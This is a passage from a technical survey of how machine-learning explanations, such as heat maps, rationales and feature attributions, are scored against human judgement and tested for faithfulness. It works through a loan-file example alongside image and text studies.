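The second measure is F1 over individual words, which can rank methods differently from the first. DeYoung and colleagues tested the word-picking method of Lei and colleagues on film reviews, with and without human rationales in its training. Adding rationales lowered its word score from 0.32 to 0.29 but raised its passage score from 0.01 to 0.12. This is probably because the version trained without rationales picked scattered words, many of which fell inside marked passages without covering enough of any one passage to match it.

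Scores with the same name may not be comparable. Muscato and colleagues also report an "IoU-F1", but compute it from the word-level overlap as 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). For a single text, this equals the word-level F1 and involves no matching of passages.

Another problem is that annotators in several of the collections marked enough text to support the answer, but not all the text that supported it. A method that selects an unmarked passage then loses precision, even if the passage supports the answer equally well. DeYoung and colleagues had annotators mark all the supporting evidence for some of the test texts. They also compared individual annotators with the reference and found an average word-level F1 of 0.87 on fact-checking and 0.62 on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. The best model scored 0.81 on fact-checking but only 0.13 on the yes/no questions.

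### Measures without a cut-off

The third ERASER measure is for methods that give every word a graded score. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, which traces precision and recall as the cut-off moves from the highest score to the lowest. Average precision is a standard way to compute the area. Go down the ranked list, note the precision at each item the person marked, and take the mean:

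$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\text{precision at the rank of } i$$

The officer's four fields rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 10th in the explanation. Precision at those ranks is 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.40, so average precision is 0.79. It is high because two of her fields are at the top. Only the order counts, so average precision would be the same if field 7 had an attribution of 0.06 instead of 0.20.

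The share of attribution inside the reference does take account of the amounts. With $a_i$ as the attribution of feature $i$,

$$\text{share inside}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

In the loan file, this is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.60. The measure is called "relevance mass accuracy" in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), "activation precision" in *Soft-CAM* (2025), and the "energy-based pointing game" elsewhere. It works like precision, so an explanation that put all its weight on field 1 would score a perfect 1 despite missing three of the officer's reasons. *Soft-CAM* pairs it with a counterpart to recall, the fraction of the marked region that the map covers. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) adds a much laxer test, which a heat map passes if it touches any clinically relevant part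 of the marked region.

Soft overlap applies the idea of intersection over union to the raw attributions. Each marked field counts as 1 and each unmarked field as 0. For attributions between 0 and 1,

$$\text{soft overlap}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}a_i}{|G|+\sum_{i\notin G}a_i}$$

The numerator is 0.60. The denominator is 4 for the marked fields plus 0.40 for the rest, so the result is 0.14. The highest possible score for this file is only 0.25, because the attributions add up to 1 while the four marked fields each count as 1. If the evaluator scaled the attributions so that the largest was 1, the same explanation would score 0.38. A soft overlap is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states how the attributions were scaled.

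Sometimes the human reference is graded too, for example when it comes from eye tracking. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) turns the gaze map and the saliency map into probability distributions and compares them in several ways, including Pearson correlation across pixels. Muscato and colleagues compute the area under the precision-recall curve against their graded word weights.

### Position on an image

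The pointing game uses only the single hottest point of a saliency map. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) counts a hit if that point lies on the object in question and a miss otherwise:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

The loan explanation gets a perfect 1 because field 1 has the highest attribution, 0.30, and the officer marked it. It would still get a 1 if the remaining 0.70 were spread over fields she had not marked, as long as each received less than 0.30.

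In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan use both the pointing game and overlap because each compensates for a weakness of the other. Overlap penalises a precise map that picks out only the decisive part of an object. The pointing game can count a noisy map as a miss if its hottest pixel is off the object, even when most of the map is on it. They averaged both measures over a whole test set to see whether they would expose a shortcut. For this test, they added a small coloured square to the corner of handwritten-digit images, then trained one model on images where the colour corresponded to the digit and another on images with random colours.

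| | Shortcut model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when colour goes with the digit | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| Accuracy when colours are random | 46.1% | 98.1% |
| Overlap with the digit | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Hottest point on the digit | 4.8% | 69.9% |
| Hottest point on the square | 93.7% | 0% |

On the images with the shortcut, the wrong model was slightly more accurate, but the right model did clearly better on both agreement measures. An overlap of 0.29 would look like a failure if reported alone, but it came from a model that was using the digits as it should. Such overlaps are more useful for comparing models than for judging a single model.

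The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart two shapes are, rather than how much they share. With $d$ as the distance between two points,

$$H(S,G)=\max\Bigl\{\max_{s\in S}\min_{g\in G}d(s,g),\;\max_{g\in G}\min_{s\in S}d(s,g)\Bigr\}$$

The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point in either shape to the nearest point in the other, so a lower value means closer agreement. If a heat map covers a tumour exactly but has one stray hot pixel 80 pixels away, the Hausdorff distance is 80 pixels, while the overlap hardly changes. The measure is useful where near misses matter, such as when a heat map runs just alongside a lesion. It makes no sense for the loan file, because the distance between field 4 and field 7 depends only on the layout of the form.

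### Comparing rankings

If the officer ranks her reasons, the evaluator can compare two ordered lists. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines several measures for this, based on interviews with 25 data scientists. The paper uses them to compare two explanations, but a person's ranking can replace one of the explanations. Twenty-four of the interviewees said importance values from different methods were not directly comparable, which is a good reason to compare ranks. Twenty-one relied on the set of top features, typically the top five to ten.

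Top-$k$ overlap is the number of features that appear in both top-$k$ lists, divided by $k$. Stricter versions also require each shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The sign matters in lending. One interviewee had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusal. The top-$k$ overlap between the two would be perfect, even though the bankruptcy had opposite effects.

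Spearman's rank correlation compares whole rankings. With $n$ features, no ties, and $d_i$ as the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose an officer's reasons are fields 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order, and the explanation's top three fields are 1, 2 and 7. The top-three overlap is 2/3. The attributions put the four fields she ranked in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. This calculation leaves out field 7 because she did not rank it.

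Including every feature can hide disagreement about the most important ones. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares the importance rankings of different models over 47 features. The correlations were between 0.83 and 0.98, largely because most features had little importance in every model, but the features that mattered most still differed substantially between models. Top-$k$ overlap is more informative for an officer who reads only the top of the list.

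### What an uninformative explanation would score

None of these scores means much unless we know what score an explanation with no information about the case would get. For the loan file, that baseline is the average score over all random shuffles of the ten attributions among the fields.

| Measure | Explanation | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, top three | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Recall, top three | 0.50 | 0.30 |
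| Overlap, top three | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| F1, top three | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pointing game | 1 | 0.40 |
| Share inside | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average precision | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Soft overlap | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The explanation scores above chance on every measure, but the margin is small. One random ordering of the fields in three puts at least two of the officer's fields in the top three, so an F1 of 0.57 on one file is very weak evidence of agreement. Stronger evidence would be a consistent advantage over many files.

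The chance level also varies from case to case. If the officer had marked eight fields instead of four, three random fields would have an expected precision of 0.80. Long top-$k$ lists also raise the chance level. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* compares top-five lists on data about criminal defendants that have only seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and two random lists would overlap by 0.71 on average.

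The area under the precision-recall curve varies greatly between collections, even for random word scores. DeYoung and colleagues report that random scores got 0.01 on long articles about clinical trials and 0.59 on short commonsense questions. LIME, the local surrogate method, got 0.54 on the commonsense questions, which is worse than random, and 0.29 on fact-checking, which is slightly better than the 0.24 that random scores got there.

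With images, the main difficulty is that photographers put things in the middle. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* reports that always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.5% on a standard set of photographs, while one explanation method scored 68.1% with one of the networks. On a harder subset, where the object filled less than a quarter of the image and another kind of object was also present, the centre scored 42.6% and the best method 72.3%. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016) had people show which parts of an image they needed to answer a question. Their maps had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with one another and 0.46 with a plain blob in the centre. A related problem is that the marked reference area can be too large. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that when it covers most of a satellite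 image, some location measures give any explanation a perfect score.

A common remedy is to correct the score for chance as kappa does, by subtracting the chance level and dividing the result by one minus the chance level. The loan file's overlap of 0.40, with a chance level of 0.23, becomes 0.22. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) applies this kind of correction to models that read DNA. The chance level there varied 3.6-fold across 268 proteins solely because of differences in the length and layout of the reference. For marked passages, *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) shows that chance agreement depends on the length of the text and on the number and length of the passages.

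The safer way to estimate a saliency map's chance level is to put random maps through the same processing and score them, rather than use the fraction of the image that the reference covers. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), on heart ultrasound, finds that fraction unreliable because even an uninformative map has structure, such as the coarse grid on which the network computes it. The resulting error differs between types of network, so it can distort the comparisons that readers want to make.

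### How far the choice of measure changes the result

In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) studied these choices together on four datasets: synthetic two-dimensional images, synthetic three-dimensional images, brain MRI slices, and chest CT scans with findings related to COVID-19. They first profiled 15 attribution methods by the shape of the strongest 10% of each heat map. They measured the share of this attribution on the edge of the area it covers, and its local entropy, which is low for coherent patches and high for scattered ones. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heat maps, and its relatives consistently gave compact regions. The shapes from other methods varied with the data. Integrated Gradients, for example, concentrated attribution on edges in some datasets and scattered it in others.

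They then compared four methods that covered the range of shapes: Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and the simple gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues. They made four references from each outline of an object or lesion: the filled region, its boundary, a bounding box and a point. They scored every combination on overlap, the pointing game, the share inside and the Hausdorff distance, with a cut-off (the top 10% of the map) and without one. They also defined the share outside, but left it out of the rankings because it is 1 minus the share inside. The version of the pointing game without a cut-off raises each attribution to a power before taking the share inside, which gives the largest attributions more weight. With a power of 2, the loan explanation would score 0.76 instead of 1.

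For each method, Karagoz and colleagues ranked the four reference shapes by how well the method's maps matched them, averaging over the measures. They did this with and without the cut-off and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. τ is the number of pairs of shapes in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1. The τ values are averages over the four methods.

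| Dataset | Kendall's τ | Methods whose best-matching shape changed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, two-dimensional | 0.67 | 1 of 4 |
| Brain MRI | 0.42 | 1 of 4 |
| Synthetic, three-dimensional | 0.42 | 2 of 4 |
| Chest CT | −0.17 | 3 of 4 |

Four shapes make six pairs, so 0.67 means that five pairs kept their order on average. On the chest scans, fewer than half did, and for Guided Grad-CAM the order reversed completely. The negative figure probably overstates the conflict, though, because only 50 of the chest scans used for testing had expert annotations and some of the scores were nearly tied. Without a cut-off, for example, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.47 standard deviations above the mean against the boundary and 0.46 against the region, and the 95% interval for the boundary score ran from 0.18 to 0.59. The order of such scores could easily change with another sample of patients.

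On the brain scans, Guided Grad-CAM had a higher average score than Grad-CAM against all four reference shapes without a cut-off, but a lower one against all four with a cut-off. A hospital that wanted the method closest to its radiologists' outlines would therefore choose differently depending on whether a cut-off was used, which many readers would regard as a technical detail.

Karagoz and colleagues also varied the cut-off from the top 1% of the map to the whole map. Pointing-game scores hardly changed, since the hottest point is the same at any cut-off. Overlap and the share inside the region changed moderately, and the Hausdorff distance changed most. For Grad-CAM on the two-dimensional synthetic images, overlap with the filled region became stable only once the evaluators kept 90% of the map, and a map that includes so much of the image explains little.

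They advise evaluators to choose a measure that suits the kind of map the explanation produces. Overlap with a filled region suits compact maps, while diffuse maps and maps that follow edges need the pointing game or the share of the map's weight that falls inside the region. They also recommend reporting several measures, some with a cut-off and some without, and showing how much any score that uses a cut-off changes when the cut-off moves.

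Matching the measure to the method is reasonable when describing one method, but risky when comparing several, because every method can look good and the scores no longer share a scale. For comparisons, evaluators should choose the reference and the measure beforehand, according to what the user needs. A radiologist who wants to be directed to the lesion needs a method that scores well on the pointing game. A bank that wants to know how much of an explanation falls outside its officers' reasons should measure the share of attribution that falls inside them. In the loan file, 0.40 of the attribution falls outside, half of it on field 7.

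## Does agreement show that an explanation is true of the model?

Even with a perfect score on all of these measures, the bank would not know what its model relied on. Agreement measures plausibility, and a plausible explanation may or may not be faithful. The bank could be in any of four situations.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The model relies on debt and income, and the explanation reports debt and income | The model relies on the postcode, and the explanation reports debt and income |
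| Implausible | The model relies on the postcode, and the explanation reports the postcode | The model relies on debt and income, and the explanation reports the day of the week |

The officer cannot tell the two plausible cases apart, or the two implausible ones. An explanation that looks wrong to her may accurately describe a bad model or misdescribe a sound one. Even so, checking explanations against expert knowledge is common. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 44.1% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or just assumed it.

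### The case against plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. For the same reason, people cannot provide correct explanations to compare it with. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement.

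They would also exclude tests of whether an explanation helps people do a task. They imagine a method that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Readers would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided. More realistically, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote learns to produce what a person would have written, which need not match how the model decided. Language models' explanations of their own answers raise a similar worry.

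Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Jin, Li and Hamarneh want them to stop using plausibility as a criterion for explanation methods, as they argue in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023). Plausibility was the most popular criterion among 181 papers that introduced an explanation method and measured its quality, with 68 using it.

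Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a microscope, which is good if it shows what is on the slide, whether or not the viewer expected it. Likewise, an explanation should be judged against the model's decision process rather than people's reasons, because people and models decide differently. An implausible explanation can be more useful than a plausible one. If a heat map for a photograph of a bee highlights the flower, and this is noted in a caption, the reader learns that the model uses flowers to recognise bees.

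They also point out that an agreement score depends on both the model and the explanation method. Training the model until its explanations look right, while keeping the method fixed, may improve the model. But if a researcher keeps the model fixed and picks the method with the best score, the explanations will look better even when the model is wrong.

To test this, Jin and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods to networks that grade brain tumours from MRI scans. They called an explanation misleading if it was highly plausible but the network gave the true grade a low probability. The methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations. This is almost inevitable, because a method that puts more of every heat map inside the tumour will also do so on scans the network gets wrong. Jin and colleagues also did not control for the methods' differences in faithfulness.

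More worryingly, in earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, they found no significant difference in plausibility between heat maps for correct and incorrect predictions, so a sensible-looking heat map was no sign that the network was right. Doctors may still treat it as one. In their study, 35 neurosurgeons rated how closely each heat map matched their clinical judgement, on a scale of 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the network and 3.82 when it did not. The gap remained after an adjustment for how easy each scan was, but some of the doctors who agreed with the network would have done so without any heat map.

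Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show that agreement can mislead badly even when the explanation is exact. They trained a linear classifier of handwritten digits, in which each pixel contributes its weight times its brightness to the score. The pixel that contributed most was always inside the box around the digit, so the pointing-game score was 100%. They then changed the weights so that the top-left corner pixel contributed most to every digit's score. The accuracy stayed at 79.51% and the explanations were still exact, but the pointing-game score fell to 0%.

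The example is less damning than it looks, because the corner pixel adds the same amount to every digit's score and so doesn't affect which digit the model chooses. The attributions are exact for the score, but someone who wants to know why the model chose a 7 over a 1 would be right to object to an explanation that ranks the corner first.

### Agreement as a diagnostic

Wang and Wang conclude that a mismatch between an explanation and human knowledge should count against the model rather than the explanation. This is also the best reason to measure agreement, because if the explanation method is faithful, the bank can learn from low agreement that its model relies on things a competent officer would reject.

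Even Jin and colleagues accept this use. They propose judging a method by how well the plausibility of its explanations tracks something users need to detect, such as wrong predictions or a known bias. The results they cite are modest so far. In the brain-tumour task, the correlation between plausibility and the probability the network gave the true grade was only about 0.3 to 0.4. In a study of enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, only two of six methods reliably detected a known shortcut.

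The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Agreement with human judgement is a bad way to choose an explanation method, but it is a reasonable way to inspect a model if there is separate evidence that the method is faithful.

### Tests that erase features

The most common tests of faithfulness remove the features that an explanation cites and see what happens to the output. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two such measures along with their collections of rationales. In the notation of Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, they are

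$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r)\qquad\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to its output for the whole case, $p(x\setminus r)$ the probability without the features in the explanation $r$, and $p(r)$ the probability with only those features. If the model relied on the cited features, removing them should lower the probability a lot and keeping only them should hardly lower it. A faithful explanation therefore has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.

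The two-feature default model from the Shapley example ignores the postcode. Its predicted risk of default is 10% with neither low income nor high debt, 20% with low income alone, 30% with high debt alone and 60% with both.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and income | 60 − 10 = 50 points | 60 − 60 = 0 points |
| Debt | 60 − 20 = 40 points | 60 − 30 = 30 points |
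| Income | 60 − 30 = 30 points | 60 − 20 = 40 points |
| Postcode | 60 − 60 = 0 points | 60 − 10 = 50 points |

If the model had relied only on the postcode, with the same starting risk and the same final risk, the explanation "debt and income" would score 0 on comprehensiveness and 50 on sufficiency, but it would still match the officer's reasons perfectly. The tests can separate the two cases because they don't use the officer's reasons.

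Tests that remove features can mislead because the altered cases may look like nothing the model saw in training. Wang and Wang masked the pixels of photographs in the order of their Grad-CAM attributions, highest first, and then in random order. The network's accuracy fell faster with the random order, probably because random holes damaged every part of the picture at once, while Grad-CAM's order removed one compact region at a time. The faster fall is therefore poor evidence that random attributions are more faithful than Grad-CAM's.

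Remove-and-retrain, a test by Hooker and colleagues that *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* describes, avoids this by training a new model on the damaged data:

$$\text{drop}(k)=\text{accuracy}(f)-\text{accuracy}(f_{-k})$$

Here $f$ is the original model, and $f_{-k}$ is a model trained and tested on cases without the top $k$ per cent of features in each explanation. If the explanation picked out features that matter, performance should drop more than it does after removing the same number of features at random. Because the new model is trained on cases with features removed, the drop does not come from testing it on a kind of input that was missing from its training data.

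But each value of $k$ requires training a new model, and an outsider checking a bank's model usually can't retrain it. The retrained models also differ from the one that made the decision. Suppose the bank's model relies only on the postcode, but debt and income predict default just as well. A model retrained without the postcode would use them and be just as accurate. The test would suggest that the postcode was unimportant, even though the original model used nothing else.

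Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail some test of this kind, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will always diverge from it on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of case, and whether that is faithful enough for the intended use.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

An explanation that barely depends on the model cannot be faithful to it. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of this dependence. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The second trains a network on the same images with shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. In both tests, a large change is a good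 sign, because it suggests that the maps depend on the model. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues measured the change with an index of structural similarity between images, rank correlation, and the correlation between summaries of the maps' edges.

The simple gradient map and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps looked much the same after the network had lost everything it had learned. Guided Backpropagation traces the output back through the network but discards negative gradients, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes both as essentially edge detectors. They outline whatever is in the picture, and people find these outlines convincing.

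Such maps can also score well on agreement, because an object's edges mostly lie on the object. Guided Grad-CAM scored higher than Grad-CAM on Karagoz and colleagues' brain scans when no cut-off was applied, so a hospital that chose by that score would have picked the method that fails the randomisation test.

How strongly a match supports the claim that a method is faithful depends on how often an unfaithful method would also match. Suppose that 80% of models reason soundly, that half of all explanation methods are faithful, and that a faithful method matches the expert exactly when the model is sound. If unfaithful methods produce noise that matches the expert 10% of the time, a match raises the probability that the method is faithful from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) = 89%. If they are edge detectors that match 90% of the time, a match is slight evidence against the method, lowering the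 probability from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.45) = 47%.

Passing the randomisation test proves little about whether an explanation is true of the model, because a method that generated noise from the network's weights would also pass, since new weights would give new noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that the rank correlation between maps fell almost to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised. The paper suggests that random weights make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, which may account for part of this drop.

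Tests of faithfulness can also give conflicting results. Jin and colleagues measured the faithfulness of their 16 methods in a different way, and Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were among the five that did relatively well.

A faithful explanation may also convey very little about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start with all the models a user thinks possible. Learning the output for one applicant rules out some of them, and learning the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it reduces the number of patterns of decisions that the remaining models can produce on a random sample of other cases. For tabular data, they prove that Shapley values are uninformative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, and that gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative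 if it may be any differentiable function. All three become informative once the user knows the model is simple enough, for example a shallow tree.

If the bank's model could be arbitrarily complex, even exact Shapley values that match the officer's reasons for one applicant do not show how the model treats other applicants. Agreement over many files is better evidence, but only of how the model treated those files. Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations.

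### What a low score can mean

When an explanation disagrees with an expert, the model may be reasoning badly, the method may be misreporting the model, or the expert's record may be incomplete. The agreement score alone cannot show which. Researchers can separate the three by planting a shortcut in the data, so that they know what the model could have used. DFKI, a German research centre, makes a similar distinction in its catalogue of evaluation measures. Comparing an explanation with a reference tests faithfulness if the reference follows from how the data were generated, and plausibility if it comes from human judgement.

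Of Bang and colleagues' two digit classifiers, for example, the shortcut model was slightly more accurate when the coloured square revealed the digit. But its most salient point lay on the digit in only 4.8% of images, compared with 69.9% for the other model.

An incomplete reference can't explain this gap, because both models were compared with the same reference and one did well. Nor can a method that ignored the model, because it would have given both models similar maps. That leaves the models themselves. Randomising the colours more than halved the shortcut model's accuracy, so that model must have been relying on colour, as its saliency maps indicated. This direct evidence is essential because planting a shortcut does not guarantee that a model will use it.

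The good model's misses are harder to interpret. In 30.1% of images, its most salient point was on neither the digit nor the square, so it must have been on the black background. These points may be noise in the gradient map, but some may mark valid evidence that the reference left out. The reference counts only white pixels as part of the digit, and a black gap in a stroke can distinguish a 3 from an 8.

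Bang and colleagues also tested a bias that occurs naturally in a collection of celebrity photographs, where people with black hair smile more often than people with blond hair. They exaggerated the bias until the expected combinations of hair and smile outnumbered the others by 100 to 1 in the training images. They used the area around the mouth as the reference. Low agreement again exposed the biased model, and they did not have to guess beforehand that hair was the problem. This is the main attraction of the approach in an ordinary audit, because a test like the one with random colours requires the auditor to suspect a particular shortcut first.

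Comparing explanations with human judgement exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut and the good reasons are in different parts of the input. If the digits themselves had been coloured, a model that relied on colour would have had its most salient points on the digit and scored well. The bank has the same problem when the model uses a field that officers accept, but in a way they would not, such as treating a high income as a sign of risk.

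### When explanation methods contradict one another

An expert who agrees with one method's explanation may disagree with another method's explanation of the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* compares six attribution methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four based on gradients. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on some defendants. The disagreement was stronger on credit data with 20 features and severe on news articles, where a pair of methods usually gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words.

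On photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two of the gradient methods, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Some of these contradictions arise because the methods measure different things, as Wang and Wang point out for linear models. Suppose a credit score adds 5 points of risk for each missed payment, and the applicant has missed none. The gradient for missed payments is 5, because one missed payment would raise her risk by 5 points. The gradient multiplied by the input is 5 × 0 = 0, because missed payments contributed nothing to her actual score. Both values are exact. The comparison of six methods found the same divide. The plain gradient consistently agreed with a smoothed version of itself, and gradient times input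 agreed with Integrated Gradients, but neither gradient method agreed with either of the other two. If an officer writes "no missed payments" as a reason, she has to say whether she means that a missed payment would have raised the risk or that missed payments added nothing to it, before anyone can score how well her reason matches an explanation.

Few practitioners have a way to handle disagreements between explanation methods. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the same paper, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. In a separate survey, people had to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. If practitioners settle such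 conflicts by picking the explanation that matches the expert's judgement, the agreement they report partly results from that choice.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it, and treats the amount of disagreement as a setting developers can adjust. This would spare users some confusion, but it would not show that the methods were right, since two methods can share a fault.

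### Training a model to match human reasons

If a model's explanations show a shortcut, a developer can try to train it away. Ross and colleagues (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had people mark the features that should not matter, and penalised the model for being sensitive to them. As *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) writes out the penalty, the total loss is

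$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(M_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat{y}_{nk}\Bigr)^{2}$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. $M_{nd}$ is 1 if someone marked feature $d$ of case $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$ for that case. The derivative measures how much a small change in the feature would move the model's log-probabilities. The weight $\lambda$ should make the two parts of the loss about equally large. For the digit images, a developer would mark the corner containing the square as irrelevant, and training would have to reduce the model's errors in some other way.

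Ross and colleagues report that models trained in this way learned rules that worked on new data, even when the training data did not determine which rule was right. A later account, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), states that this depends on the explanation being faithful, in which case constraining it changes the model's behaviour. It also describes how to search for models that decide in qualitatively different ways when nobody can say beforehand which features are irrelevant. Experts have helped to remove shortcuts from models that predict court rulings.

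The penalty covers only small changes. A network's output could be constant for colours near red and constant for colours near blue, but differ between red and blue. Its gradients in the corner would then be zero on every training image, and its explanations would look perfect, even though the colour still determined the answer. Testing the model with random colours would reveal this.

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, left the explanation out of the loss so that the model could not learn to manipulate it. They combined two losses,

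$$L=w_1L_{\text{text}}+w_2L_{\text{rationale}}\qquad w_1+w_2=1$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss on whole texts. $L_{\text{rationale}}$ rewards the model for giving the correct class a higher score when it sees only the words that people marked than when it sees random words from the same text. They trained a series of models with different weights and chose one for each task. The table shows the change from ordinary training, in percentage points of accuracy and then in points (out of 100) of agreement between LIME's explanations and the human marks, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve.

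| | DistilBERT | BERT-Mini | Word-frequency model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | −0.8, +1.1 | −0.8, +2.5 | −9.4, +7.0 |
| Film reviews | −0.3, +0.5 | +0.3, +0.4 | +0.6, +0.9 |
| Tweets | +0.1, +1.3 | +0.4, +0.6 | +0.2, +0.4 |

Only the word-frequency model on hate speech lost much performance as agreement improved. In five of the nine cases, both performance and agreement rose. Most of the gains are small, though, and the researchers picked the models by eye from the test results, so some of the gains may be luck. The average also includes texts that had no room to improve. With DistilBERT on hate speech, the explanations for about half of the best-explained texts matched the human marks perfectly from the start. Without those texts, agreement rose by 3.3 points instead of 1.1.

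Jacovi and Goldberg argued that pursuing plausibility is an ethical problem, because the explanation then serves to convince the user. Resck and colleagues reply that they change only how the model decides, never the explanation method. Their tests of faithfulness give this reply limited support. For DistilBERT on hate speech, sufficiency improved by 0.25, meaning the model did much better when it saw only the words in the explanation. But the new loss had trained it on such short extracts, so it would probably have improved at them anyway. Comprehensiveness fell by 0.03, though it should have risen if the model had come to depend more on the cited words. Resck and colleagues also trained only the final layer, so the features that the earlier layers extract from the text stayed the same.

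In Chan and colleagues' system, one network makes the prediction and another learns to pick out the words that explain it. If the two networks are separate, training for agreement with human marks changes only the network that picks the words, so it makes the explanation look more human but cannot change the reasons for the prediction. A second penalty, based on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, pushes the predicting network to depend on the chosen words, in effect changing the model to fit the explanation. In another version, the networks share most of their parameters, so training for agreement changes both.

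Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show that an explanation is not guaranteed to be true of the model even if the predicting network sees only the chosen words, as in the beer-review model of Lei and colleagues. They trained a classifier to guess such a model's decisions from the positions of the chosen words alone. On film reviews, it was right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The positions therefore carried information about the decision that no reader would notice, although this does not prove that the model used it.

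Training the selecting network to copy human marks can further obscure the basis for a rating. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a viewer who liked a film about the history of Iran but was disappointed that it was so short. The selecting network could produce a negative rating because of the word "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", the word a person would have marked. The predicting network would receive nothing else, and the highlight would agree perfectly with the human reference. To discover the real reason for the rating, someone would have to replace "Iran" with the name of another country and check whether the rating changed.

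## How well do explanations match the reasoning of doctors?

Chest X-rays allow an unusually direct comparison because a radiologist can mark a finding on the same image given to the model. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven ways of producing saliency maps. The networks had learned to detect ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, lung lesions, and devices such as pacemakers and tubes. They were trained on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays labelled with which findings are present but not where they are.

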